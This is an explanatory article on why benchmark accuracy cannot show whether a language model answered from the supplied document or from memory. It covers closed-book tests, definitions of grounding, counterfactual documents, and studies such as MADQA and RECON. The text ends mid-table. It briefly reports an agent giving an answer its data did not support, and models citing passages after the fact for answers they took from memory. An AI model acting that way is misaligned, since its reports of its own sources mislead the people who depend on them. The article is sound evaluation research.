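# Why accuracy on question-answering benchmarks cannot show whether an answer came from the document or from memory

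## What does it mean to answer from a document rather than from memory?

Document question answering is the task of answering a question using a text supplied with it, such as an encyclopedia article, a contract or a company's annual filing. Researchers compare language models on this task with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These benchmarks are meant to measure reading, but a language model also retains many facts from its training and would answer some questions correctly without the document. *Parametric memory* is what a model can state from its trained weights (its parameters) with no document supplied.

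### The parts of a benchmark item

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) represents a benchmark item as $(q, C, a^*, E^*)$, where $q$ is a question, $C$ is the context (one or more documents), $a^*$ is a reference answer, and $E^*$ is the set of passages that support that answer. These passages are the *gold evidence*, and an item has them only if the benchmark's makers marked them. The model returns an answer, along with citations if it is instructed to give them.

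The following example is adapted from one in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). The question is "How old was George Harrison when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out?" The document is the Wikipedia article on Harrison, and the reference answer is 25. The gold evidence is a short passage with his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of his solo debut, November 1968. The passage doesn't state his age, so a reader has to calculate it from the two dates.

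Gold evidence is mainly useful for diagnosing errors. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of very long documents, records the supporting pages for each question because otherwise it is hard to tell whether a system missed the right page, used the wrong one, or ignored a condition in the question.

The older way to mark an answer is by string match. A script lowercases the model's answer and the reference, strips articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether the two match. This is quick to run but often too strict. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) checked by hand 150 answers that such a script had marked wrong on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and found that only 62% were truly wrong. For a question about where the US launches space shuttles from, the reference was "florida", so the script rejected the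 model's answer, a launch pad at Kennedy Space Center, which is in Florida.

A second language model now often does the marking instead. This judge receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and returns a verdict. Judges handle differences in wording well. On 150 long-document answers in *DocScope* (2026), every judge model tested agreed with human annotators more than 96% of the time. But a judge, like the model being tested, can be swayed by its memory when the text contradicts it, which matters for any experiment whose reference answers are deliberately false. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with false ones and asked judges to mark strictly against them. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 96% to 36%, largely because it rejected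 answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

Neither method normally uses the document. The judge in *VisProve* (2026), a study of questions about scientific papers, receives no pages or evidence regions, so the study treats the judge's score only as a signal of answer quality. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on company filings, acknowledges in its judge prompt that without the retrieved evidence the judge cannot tell whether extra material in an answer has any basis. The prompt therefore tells the judge to penalise only direct contradictions of the reference.

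### How facts get into the weights

A language model picks up facts as a by-product of pretraining, the long first stage of training, and nobody enters them one by one. A program shows the model enormous amounts of text with words hidden and adjusts the parameters to make the hidden words more probable. T5, the Google model that Roberts and colleagues used, trained on sentences with gaps, including one about President Franklin Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. Training keeps parameter values that help fill such a gap, and the model retains the fact through those values.

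When a model answers without a document, its facts come from its training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) showed this by comparing ordinary models with models trained on anonymised text. The models answered questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set built on Wikipedia, without seeing the passages. An ordinary three-billion-parameter model got 39.7% right, while its counterpart trained on anonymised text got 1.9%.

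How accurately a model answers from memory depends on its size and on how often the answer appeared in its training data. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models whose entire training corpus is public. It searched that corpus for the answers to benchmark questions and found them for 66% of Natural Questions items and 71% of SQuAD items. When given no document, the larger models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in over fifty corpus documents as on those whose answers appeared in five or fewer. The smallest models, at about 560 million parameters, got almost nothing right however common the answer was.

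Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and repetition into one formula. They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, checked the references against bibliographic databases, and fitted

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often it appears in training data), $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the Greek letters are fitted constants. The two variables explain 60% of the variation across 16 models. Because they add inside the curve, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. A document whose contents lie beyond one model's memory may therefore be well within the next one's, quite apart from contamination, the presence of the test material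 itself in the training data. The gains do not run all one way: *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that models lose some, even very frequent ones, while they pick up others.

### Memorising, recalling and guessing

A model that is given no document can answer "25" for Harrison in several ways, and a marking script gives the same point for each.

The model might have memorised the Wikipedia passage word for word. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use "memorisation" only for near-exact reproduction of a sequence seen before, which typically fails when the wording changes more than slightly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) recovered the whole first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from the novel's first few words,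 although most of the 14 models they tested had not memorised most of the 200 books.

Factual recall is looser, because the model produces the fact without reproducing any particular sentence that stated it. Recall still depends on how the question is worded. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda et al., 2026) kept the fact fixed and changed only the name in the question. One model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Across 13 models, aliases and abbreviations disrupted the answers much more than spelling changes did.

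*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a fact is stored in a model's weights from whether a question can bring it out. To test storage, the researchers gave models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact, then had them complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 supplied 95–98% of facts this way. A stricter test of recall required the models to answer four questions about the same fact without reasoning first. The questions varied in phrasing and covered both directions (who did it, and what they did). The models failed this test for 25–33% of facts. A wrong answer without the document is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing from the weights, since the text around a fact may prompt the model to recall it even when a question alone does not.

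A model could also infer the answer to the Harrison item by recalling his birth date and the release date separately and subtracting, even if his age at the time never appeared in its training data.

The model could also guess. The Beatles were young men in 1968, so an age in the mid-twenties is a reasonable guess for any of them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary marking encourages guessing, since a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. How much luck adds to a score depends on the form of the question. A random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times. Guessing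 seems to add little on open questions with short answers. When Gu and colleagues found no answer in the training corpus, a 1.9-billion-parameter model was still right on 0.8% of Natural Questions items and 1.5% of SQuAD items, and their search may have missed some of those facts.

### Closed book, open book and oracle

The simplest way to see what a model can do from memory is to take the document away. Roberts and colleagues named this set-up closed-book question answering, after closed-book exams. They took three question sets that came with supporting material, discarded the material, and trained T5 to answer from the question alone. Their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 42.8 on WebQuestions, against 42.4 for the best system in their comparison that looked things up. On Natural Questions it trailed, 35.2 to 41.5. They wanted to demonstrate how much a model could store,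 but their results also meant that a model could score respectably on those sets without a document.

In the *closed-book condition*, the model receives only the question "How old was George Harrison when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out?" If it answers "25", the answer came from the weights, whether by recall, inference or luck.

In the *open-book condition*, the model receives the question together with the Wikipedia article, passages picked out by a retrieval program, or a search tool. It can now find the two dates among thousands of words about the Beatles and subtract, but it can also still produce "25" from memory, as it did before.

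The *oracle condition* gives the model the question and only the gold evidence, the short passage with both dates, so the model doesn't have to search for it. Researchers often treat the result as the best a model could do with the document, but Xia warns that this isn't guaranteed, because the gold evidence can leave out neighbouring sentences that would have helped.

Accuracy can depend heavily on whether a model is given a document. In *NanoKnow*, one 2.2-billion-parameter model was tested on SQuAD questions whose answers were in its training data. It answered 23% of them closed-book, 59% with a 200-word extract from one of its own training documents, centred on the answer, and 78% with the original SQuAD paragraph. Yet supplying the right paragraph does not stop a model from using memory. Given that paragraph, the same model matched the reference on 72% of questions whose answers were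 in its training data and on 61% of the rest. When a judge model scored the answers, the gap was four points instead of eleven, so part of it is due to phrasing, and questions about widely covered topics may be easier to answer from a paragraph. Still, all the larger models did better on questions whose answers were in their training data.

### Three meanings of "grounded"

Researchers describe an answer that rests on a document as *grounded* in it, and they use the word for at least three different relations.

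In one sense, answering from a document means that the document supports the answer. Rashkin and colleagues count an answer $s$ as attributable to a passage $P$ if an ordinary listener would agree to the statement "According to $P$, $s$". According to the passage, Harrison was 25, so the answer passes. *GRACE* (2026) uses "grounded" in a similar way, for questions whose correct answer follows from the passage alone. Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, also applies the term to wrong answers about benefit rules that happen to equal the value set by some other documented rule, and states explicitly that this makes no claim about the process inside the model. The same is true of support in general, because it is a relation between two pieces of text that one could check without knowing that a model was involved.

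A second usage concerns what the system displays. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026), a survey of systems that combine reasoning with search, calls a system "hard-grounded" when it has to support, cite, revise or withhold its claims. An answer can be supported without being cited, as when a model answers only "25".

The third relation is dependence, which means that the document's contents caused the model to give the answer it did. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) counts a citation as faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and has a causal effect on it. A citation can be accurate without that effect. For example, a model may produce "25" from memory and then cite the passage with the dates because it fits. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly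 one in seven citations on Wikipedia-based questions were produced this way. Dependence also doesn't guarantee either of the other two relations. If a model takes both dates from the article, subtracts the years incorrectly and answers "26" with no reference, its answer depends on the document, but the document doesn't support it and the model hasn't cited it.

From here on, "document-grounded" describes an answer that depends on the document, because dependence is what distinguishes reading from remembering. Such an answer would change, or the model would withdraw it, if the relevant content of the document changed or disappeared. Suppose someone edits the Harrison article so that his year of birth is 1940. An answer that depends on the article becomes 28, while an answer from memory stays at 25. Using questions about capital cities, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs.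 Context?* that models differ in whether they follow the text or their memory when the two conflict. Deleting the dates is a different test from altering them, because a model that remembers Harrison's age but follows the article when the two conflict would answer 28 after the edit and still answer 25 after the deletion.

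## Why can a score based on final answers not tell the two apart?

*Outcome-only accuracy* is the share of questions on which a model's final answer matches the reference answer. A model can raise this score by reading the document better or by remembering more, so two models can reach the same score in different ways.

### Two systems that both score 80%

Suppose a model can recall the answers to a share $k$ of a benchmark's questions and can read the answers to a share $r$ out of the documents. Suppose also that either route is enough for a correct answer, and that the two are independent, so that the model reads equally well on questions it remembers and questions it doesn't. The model then fails only where both routes fail, which gives

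$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (1-k)(1-r).$$

System A can answer few questions from memory but is good at finding answers in the document ($k = 0.10$, $r = 0.78$). System B can answer many more from memory but is worse at using the document ($k = 0.60$, $r = 0.50$). Both score 80%, but a much larger share of System B's correct answers comes from memory.

| Out of 100 questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
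| Correct by recall only | 2 | 30 |
| Correct by reading only | 70 | 20 |
| Correct by either route | 8 | 30 |
| Wrong | 20 | 20 |

Private documents, such as a firm's internal contracts, are normally not in the training data. On these, $k$ falls to zero and accuracy equals $r$, so System A would score 78% and System B 50%. A firm that compared only their benchmark scores would have no reason to prefer A.

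Any $k$ from 0 to 0.8 also gives a score of 80% if $r = (0.8-k)/(1-k)$. The possibilities range from a model that remembers nothing and reads 80% of the answers to one that remembers 80% and can't read at all. Adding more questions would measure the 80% more precisely but wouldn't narrow this range. The score can also rank a worse reader higher. A model with $k = 0.70$ and $r = 0.40$ scores 82%, ahead of System A, though it reads about half as well.

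Psychologists found the same equation when they studied human memory. A person may recognise a word from an earlier list because they recollect meeting it there or because it feels familiar. If these happen independently with probabilities $R$ and $F$, the chance of recognising the word is $R + F - RF$, which is the accuracy formula multiplied out. One score cannot determine two unknowns, so in 1991 Larry Jacoby added a second test, as Balota (2026) recounts in *Attention, memory and consciousness*. Participants read some words and later heard others. In the first test they had to call any of these words "old", and in the second only the words they had heard. Participants who recollected reading a word would reject it in the second test, so a word they had read would be called "old" only if it felt familiar and they did not recollect reading it, which has probability $F(1-R)$. Subtracting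 that from the first test's score for the words they had read leaves $R$. The equivalent in document question answering is to test with a *counterfactual document*, a copy edited to remove the supported answer or replace it with another.

Jacoby's critics mostly attacked the assumption of independence, which is doubtful for language models too. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar entities in documents with fictitious ones. Models then reasoned less accurately, but their wrong answers were rarely facts they remembered about the original entities. This suggests that familiarity helps with reading itself, in which case System B might fall below 50% on private documents.

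Without the assumption, the score is harder to interpret because it depends on three unknowns instead of two. Accuracy becomes $k + r - b$, where $b$ is the share of questions on which both routes work. With System B's values of $k$ and $r$, accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on $b$.

Xia makes the same point without assuming anything about separate routes. Two systems can both score 0.60 with the documents while one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50 without them. A closed-book score narrows the possibilities, but it requires a separate measurement because it can't be worked out from the open-book score.

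### Two agents that produce the same run

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), Zhang and Li prove that examining each answer individually, along with the steps that led to it, isn't enough either. They study AI agents that answer biology questions by running code on supplied data, but their argument applies equally well to documents.

In their set-up, an agent receives a task and some evidence $E$. It takes a series of actions, such as opening a file or running a calculation, and gets a result from each. The trajectory $\tau$ is the record of these actions and results. The agent then gives an answer $a$. An evaluator is any function $M(\tau, a, c^*)$ that turns the trajectory, the answer and the reference answer $c^*$ into a score. Outcome-only accuracy is an evaluator that does not depend on $\tau$.

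They define grounding by what happens when someone edits the evidence. A grounded answer meets three conditions:

- It stays the same if the edit leaves the supported answer alone.
- It changes, or the agent warns that the evidence is insufficient, if the edit removes the support.
- It becomes the newly supported answer if the edit reverses the evidence.

Their Proposition 1 states that for any trajectory and answer observed on $E$, there are two possible agents that produce exactly that trajectory and answer on $E$ but respond differently to some edit of $E$. Therefore, no evaluator using only runs on the original evidence can determine whether an answer is grounded.

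The question about George Harrison's age shows how the proof works. Suppose two agents, $\pi$ and $\tilde{\pi}$, both open the Wikipedia article, copy out his date of birth and the album's release date, subtract, and answer 25. If someone changes the year of birth in the article from 1943 to 1940, $\pi$ answers 28 but $\tilde{\pi}$ still answers 25. Both agents are possible because an agent is a rule that assigns behaviour to inputs, and its behaviour on one input does not fix its behaviour on another. On the original article, the evaluator receives the same trajectory, answer and reference answer for both, so it must give them the same score. But $\tilde{\pi}$ fails the third condition, while $\pi$ can meet all three.

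The same construction works for a whole benchmark. If the two agents give the same answers on every original document and differ only on edited copies, every average over the benchmark will be the same for both. Running each question many times doesn't help, since the two agents could also give each possible answer with the same probability.

The proof follows almost directly from the definition. Grounding is defined by how an agent behaves on documents that the evaluator never supplied, and its behaviour on the original document can't settle that by itself. The proposition doesn't show that agents like $\tilde{\pi}$ are common, or that a run carries no information. Someone who knows that a document was written after a model's training ended can rule out many explanations based on memory, but that knowledge comes from outside the run. Agents like $\tilde{\pi}$ do exist in practice. In one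 of Zhang and Li's tests, an agent noticed that a gene was missing from its data and gave that gene as its answer anyway.

### Why the visible steps don't settle it

*Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends evaluating a model's process as well as its answer, partly because a correct answer may reflect recall. If a log shows that the model never opened the file, the model can't have read it. But a log that shows the model opening the file and quoting both dates is compatible with either $\pi$ or $\tilde{\pi}$, since they share the same trajectory. Written reasoning also may not describe how the model produced its answer, since a model that remembers "25" could still write out a correct subtraction.

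Another option is to ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters produce such reports. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a simple factual question, and labelled its source as "context" (the document) or "knowledge". Asked for the capital of France, a model given the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" would answer "Paris" and report context. If the sentence were about melting snow instead, it would still answer "Paris" but report knowledge.

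After the models answered but before asking about the source, the researchers edited the models' stored internal state. Removing the document from that state, or replacing it with another, never changed which source the models reported. When the researchers copied in the state for the question and answer from a run with a different document, the report followed the copied state every time, even though the words of the question and answer were identical. So these models relied on a trace left by answering, rather than simply rereading the document. But Afendulev and colleagues could not tell whether this trace records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. They also kept only runs in which the model had initially given the expected report, so the experiment doesn't measure how reliable such reports are.

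Researchers can also examine a model's internal state, an approach that Proposition 1 does not cover. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states of nine models with and without a document in the prompt. They used the difference to predict whether the document was likely to have been in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored between 0.71 and 0.95, while the best methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored at most 0.60.

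The method may partly detect age, because the "seen" Wikipedia passages were older than the "unseen" ones. On another dataset, it did no better than chance. More importantly, a model that saw a document in training could answer from memory, but it may not have done so. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not certify the source of any individual answer.

### When the model both knows the fact and reads it

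System B could answer 30 of its 100 questions from either memory or the document alone. The Harrison question might be one of them, if the model has memorized that he was 25 and can also work it out from the dates in the article. It would then still answer 25 if either the memory or the dates were missing, but not if both were.

Philosophers of causation have the same difficulty. The best-known theory in the field, published by David Lewis in 1973, holds roughly that one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. The theory has trouble with preemption, where a backup cause would otherwise have produced the same effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis eventually revised the theory substantially in response to doubts about such cases.

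A model might produce "25" entirely from memory, with the dates as an unused backup, or it might use both memory and the dates. Deleting the dates leaves the answer at 25 in either case, so deletion can't show which one happened.

Studies of model internals suggest that memory and the document can contribute to an answer to different degrees. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) assigns separate contributions to memory and the document at each step of a model's written explanation, and tracks the difference between them. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) measured how strongly the subject of a question triggers recall inside Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023. The measure fell from 0.2 to about 0.04 when the prompt contained a relevant passage, so the passage largely replaced memory in that model.

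Afendulev and colleagues found that they could also shift models toward either source. They gave two models false documents, such as one stating that the capital of France is Tokyo, and told them to rely on the documents. Adjusting the models' internal state as they answered made one model switch to the remembered answer in 71% of cases and the other in 51%. Both answers were evidently available inside the model, and the adjustment affected which one it gave.

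Philosophers usually hold that believing something for a particular reason means that the reason causes the belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the reason may be sufficient by itself or only one contributing cause. By the same standard, a single answer can come from both a document and memory.

Two narrower questions do have definite answers: would the model give the same answer without the passage, and would its answer change to match an edited passage? For a model that has memorized Harrison's age but follows the text when the two conflict, the answer to both is yes.

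Zhang and Li's definition allows for such a model, and they say that their measure does not penalise prior knowledge. Once the dates are gone from the article, the model can still answer 25 as long as it points out that the article no longer supports an answer.

### Does the source matter if the answer is right?

Someone who asks how old Harrison was wants the right age, and 25 is right whether it came from the document or from the model's memory. One could therefore argue that the accuracy of final answers already measures what users care about.

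This objection has a long history in philosophy. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a true belief about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there as well as knowledge does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* also describes a modern version by Linda Zagzebski, who compares true beliefs to cups of coffee. A good cup from a reliable machine is no better than an equally good cup from an unreliable one.

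The comparison is persuasive for a single answer, but a benchmark's makers already have the answers. They want to know how a model will do on documents outside the benchmark. That is more like choosing a coffee machine than judging a cup of coffee, and reliability matters when choosing a machine. Plato's reply to Socrates's puzzle is also practical. He says that a traveller who knows the way is less likely to give up when the road seems to turn in the wrong direction.

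The source matters most clearly for private documents, where memory is of little use and the gap between System A and System B becomes visible.

Where the answer came from also matters when a document corrects or updates something the model learned in training, as when a company restates last year's revenue or a country elects a new leader. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that nobody can change a fact in a model's weights as precisely as an entry in a database, so the simplest way to give a model the new fact is to put it in the document. A model that ignores the document will repeat the old fact. If every document in a benchmark agrees with what the model learned in training, this fault does not lower its score.

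Some answers also have to pass an audit. An official who decides a benefits claim may have to show that the decision rests on the claimant's file. If a model answers from memory and attaches a matching passage, a reviewer can confirm that the file supports the answer, but can't tell whether the model would have answered differently if the file had supported a different answer.

Even a user who only wants correct answers has some reason to care where they come from. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors were substantially more likely when a model used the wrong source for the task, especially when a misleading document overrode correct information from its memory. But models still made many errors when they used the right source.

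That finding also shows that the document isn't always the better source. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trained a model to rely on its own knowledge when retrieved text is wrong. On questions the model could already answer without any text, its accuracy when given misleading text was on average 22.89% higher than with a comparison method. A user with a bad search engine would be better off with that model than with one that always follows the retrieved text.

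Which source a model should use depends partly on what the user asked for. *Task Matters* (2025) separates tasks into those that call for the document, memory, or both. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives an example in which a document names David Nutter as the director of the film *Supercock*, but the model has learned that Gus Trikonis directed it. The model should say Nutter if the user asks for an answer "based on this document", and Trikonis if the user asks for the model's own knowledge.

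Which source a model should use can also depend on the kind of fact, so *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) treats facts that change over time, or that people dispute, separately from stable ones. If a fact is stable and well known, such as the chemical symbol for gold, a user who hasn't asked the model to rely on a particular text loses nothing when it answers from memory. If a firm's own documents are as familiar to the models as the benchmark's, and its questions are similar, System A and System B would serve the firm equally well.

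## How many questions can models answer without the documents, and why?

Models' closed-book accuracy varies widely between benchmarks. A correct answer without the document can have several causes, and the cause matters because only some of them would help a model with a firm's private documents.

### Early reading tests

Researchers began testing question-answering models without the documents before those models had much general knowledge. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested models on altered copies of five reading tests. They scrambled the passages in some copies, so that a model had only the question to use, and shuffled the questions in others, so that it had only the passage.

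In the Children's Book Test, a model is given 20 sentences from a story and has to choose which of ten candidate words is missing from the 21st. When the missing word was a verb, a model without the story got 55.7% right, and the same type of model with the story got 52.5%. The story didn't improve that model's accuracy because the words around a gap often show which verb fits. On one of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories, a model given only the questions scored 91%, compared with 93% when it was also given the stories.

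SQuAD was much harder to answer from the question alone. In Kaushik and Lipton's 2018 study, the question-only model scored 4.0 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, compared with 79.1 for the full model, and they called the benchmark unusually well designed. But their model could answer only by selecting a stretch of the text it was given, so it couldn't produce an answer from memory. Modern language models can, and in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, even one with only 135 million parameters scored 11.2% on SQuAD without the passages. Larger ones did much better. The scoring methods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but models can now clearly answer some SQuAD questions from memory.

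In multiple-choice tests, the options can also give the answer away. *STARC* (2020) examined RACE, a set of English exams with four options per question. RoBERTa, an early language model trained on RACE, chose the right option for nearly half the questions without the passage. Given only the options, it still got 40.0% right, well above the 25% expected from chance.

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, looked for test questions that models had already seen in training. These benchmarks have a training set, from which a model learns the task, and a separate test set. They checked 1,000 test questions by hand in each of three benchmarks and found that between 27.5% and 33.6% had a paraphrase in the training set with the same answer. Most of the paraphrases were very close. For example, the test question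 "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" was in the training set with "does" instead of "plays".

Models scored on average 25 points below their overall scores on test questions that shared neither their wording nor their answer with the training set. Lewis and colleagues put the average gap between repeated and non-repeated questions at 63 points. On Natural Questions, the 11-billion-parameter T5 model, working without documents, got 77.2% of the repeated questions right and 9.4% of the new ones. The best system that retrieved documents fell from 71.3% to 34.5%, so it still benefited from repetition even with documents to read.

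Lewis and colleagues also wrote a program that found the most similar training question and returned its answer. It scored 26.7% on Natural Questions, about the same as BART, a language model answering from memory. But some of the drop on new questions probably has another cause. Countries and famous people recur as answers, so the questions left after removing overlaps tend to have rarer answers and may be harder.

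### Six models guess at MADQA

MADQA is a more recent benchmark with 2,250 questions about 800 public PDFs, including government reports, financial filings and restaurant menus. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* introduced it in March 2026. People wrote all the questions, and their guidelines required each one to be answerable from the documents without outside knowledge.

To measure how often models could answer without the documents, the researchers gave six of them only the questions and told them to guess, not to refuse, and to pick at random on yes/no questions. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then sorted the correct guesses by question type. "Two-option" questions in the table include yes/no questions and those that name two alternatives, such as which of two counties is larger.

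| Model | Correct without documents | On two-option questions | On other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 (9.1%) | 32 | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47 (9.5%) | 27 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 (9.7%) | 27 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 (10.7%) | 29 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 (13.1%) | 32 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 75 (15.2%) | 34 | 41 |

Without the documents, models answered an average of 11.2% of the questions correctly. The counts and percentages imply about 495 questions, because the researchers used MADQA's 500-question test set instead of all 2,250 questions. They had also reserved a fifth of that set for questions that almost no model could answer even with the documents. If models guessed none of those hundred correctly, their average on the remaining questions was about 14%. The average for the whole benchmark could therefore differ from 11.2%.

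The researchers attribute about 3 of the 11.2 points to chance and about 8 to recall of training data. They count half of each model's correct answers to two-option questions as chance, which may be too low. A model that guessed at random on 60 such questions would get about 30 right, all by luck, but the researchers would count only 15 as luck. The six models averaged 30 correct answers on two-option questions, or 6.1% of the test set. According to the paper, they did better than random guessing, so luck can't explain all of those answers, but it could explain well over 3 points. Recall would then account for between 5 and 8 points.

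The table fits this reading. The number of correct answers on two-option questions hardly changes from the weakest model to the strongest, as one would expect if those answers were largely luck. On the other questions, the number of correct answers triples from the weakest model to the strongest.

The correct answers to the other questions don't all come from memory either. GPT-5 stated that a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened in 1934, which would be very hard to guess. But it also expanded MOTCA, which the question identified as an Afghan ministry, to "Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation", which a model could work out from the initials.

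### Is the rest "genuine comprehension"?

Given the low scores without documents, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* argues that if a model scores over 80% with them, the additional 70 or more points "represent genuine comprehension".

The models with both scores gained a little less than that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest, rising from 10.7% to 80.6% when it could search the documents, while GPT-5 rose from 15.2% to 77.7%. These gains are still large enough to show that the models needed the documents to get most of the questions right.

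But a document can also help a model answer from memory. Calderon and colleagues found that the text around a fact can prompt a model to recall it when a question alone does not, and a page of a public report could do the same for GPT-5. Because GPT-5 would have missed the question without the document, a researcher using this comparison would classify the fact as unknown and attribute the later correct answer to comprehension.

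Reading is still the likelier explanation for most of the gain. For example, the answer to one MADQA question, about the cost of food and drinks at an event at Bar 101, is a handwritten entry in a financial statement. Few models are likely to have memorised that. But the experiment doesn't measure how often cued recall happens, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from comprehension. The paper's limitations section is more careful, and describes the scores as a mixture of ability to use the documents and some prior exposure to them.

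### RECON's filter

Models can also answer questions about documents they cannot have seen. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) uses 24 fictional case files about crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. A program fixed the facts of each case and a language model wrote them up as prose. Arya then asked three models (GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) all 1,604 questions without giving them the files, and discarded the 190 (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly.

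MADQA's 11.2% is an average of model scores, while RECON's similar figure is the share of questions that at least two of three models answered correctly. Two or three models were right on each discarded question, and at most one was right on each of the 1,414 others, so the three models' average score could have been anywhere from 7.9% to 41.2%.

The "two of three" rule largely determines how many questions go. Suppose that each model had a 21.4% chance of answering any given question correctly, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are right is

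$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.118 \quad \text{for } p = 0.214,$$

which matches Arya's figure. If one correct answer were enough to discard a question, the same models would remove 51% of the benchmark, and if all three had to be right they would remove 1%. Real models tend to know the same facts and make similar guesses, so the true range would be narrower.

Other benchmarks use different thresholds for removing questions. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *KMMMU*, list several filters used to keep benchmarks difficult. MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, dropped questions that at least three of four text-only models solved, while MMLU-Pro, a text-only set, dropped those that more than four of eight models solved. The results also depend on which models were available at the time, so a stronger model might answer some of the 1,414 questions that Arya kept.

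Scores without documents also depend on the instructions. Arya told the models to decline unless they were confident, whereas the MADQA prompt made them guess. A low score may therefore only mean that the model followed an instruction to be cautious.

### Four reasons a model can be right without the document

Sometimes a model can answer without the document because it saw the test question and its answer during training. The repeated questions that Lewis and colleagues found are a mild case, since they came from the benchmark's own training set. A language model's training text can also include published test sets, or blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce their questions. A model that has memorised an item can answer it without understanding the subject, but it loses that advantage on new questions.

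A model may instead have memorised the source document without ever seeing the question. MADQA's questions were new, but its PDFs were public, so when GPT-5 correctly gave 1977 as the peak year for the Tennessee Valley Authority's sulphur dioxide emissions, it may have been recalling the report that MADQA used. Writing new questions doesn't prevent this, because a model that remembers a document can answer many questions about it.

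The answer may also be common knowledge. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a model that was asked about a SQuAD passage on Super Bowl 50 without seeing the passage. It answered several of the questions correctly because the game was widely reported, though it added some false details. Removing that passage from the training data would have made little difference. MADQA has similar questions, such as who the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction was in 2014.

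Larger models tend to have broader knowledge. *OKBench* (2025), an automatically generated benchmark, tested models on open-ended questions, without answer options. Without any text, Google's Gemma 3 scored 4.6% at one billion parameters and 17.2% at 27 billion. With the passage containing the answer, the two scored 70.1% and 89.8%. But an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 2.7% without text, while a smaller one from a later release scored 5.2%.

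Finally, a question's format can make the answer guessable. This is probably what happened with RECON, since no model could have memorised its fictional files. About a quarter of its questions (392) ask the model to choose one of six options. If three models guessed independently, at least two would be right 7.4% of the time, which would flag about 29 of these questions. Another 324 questions give the model a set of events and ask only for their order. A model can place the collection of a sample before the laboratory's report on it without reading the file, because investigations usually proceed in that order. Arya doesn't attribute the 190 questions to particular causes, but lucky guesses and predictable sequences could account for many of them.

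Benchmark makers can remove some of these advantages by changing the questions or documents, but no single change removes all four:

| Cause | Removed by new questions on the same documents? | Removed by private documents? | Removed by open-ended questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memorised source documents | No | Yes | No |
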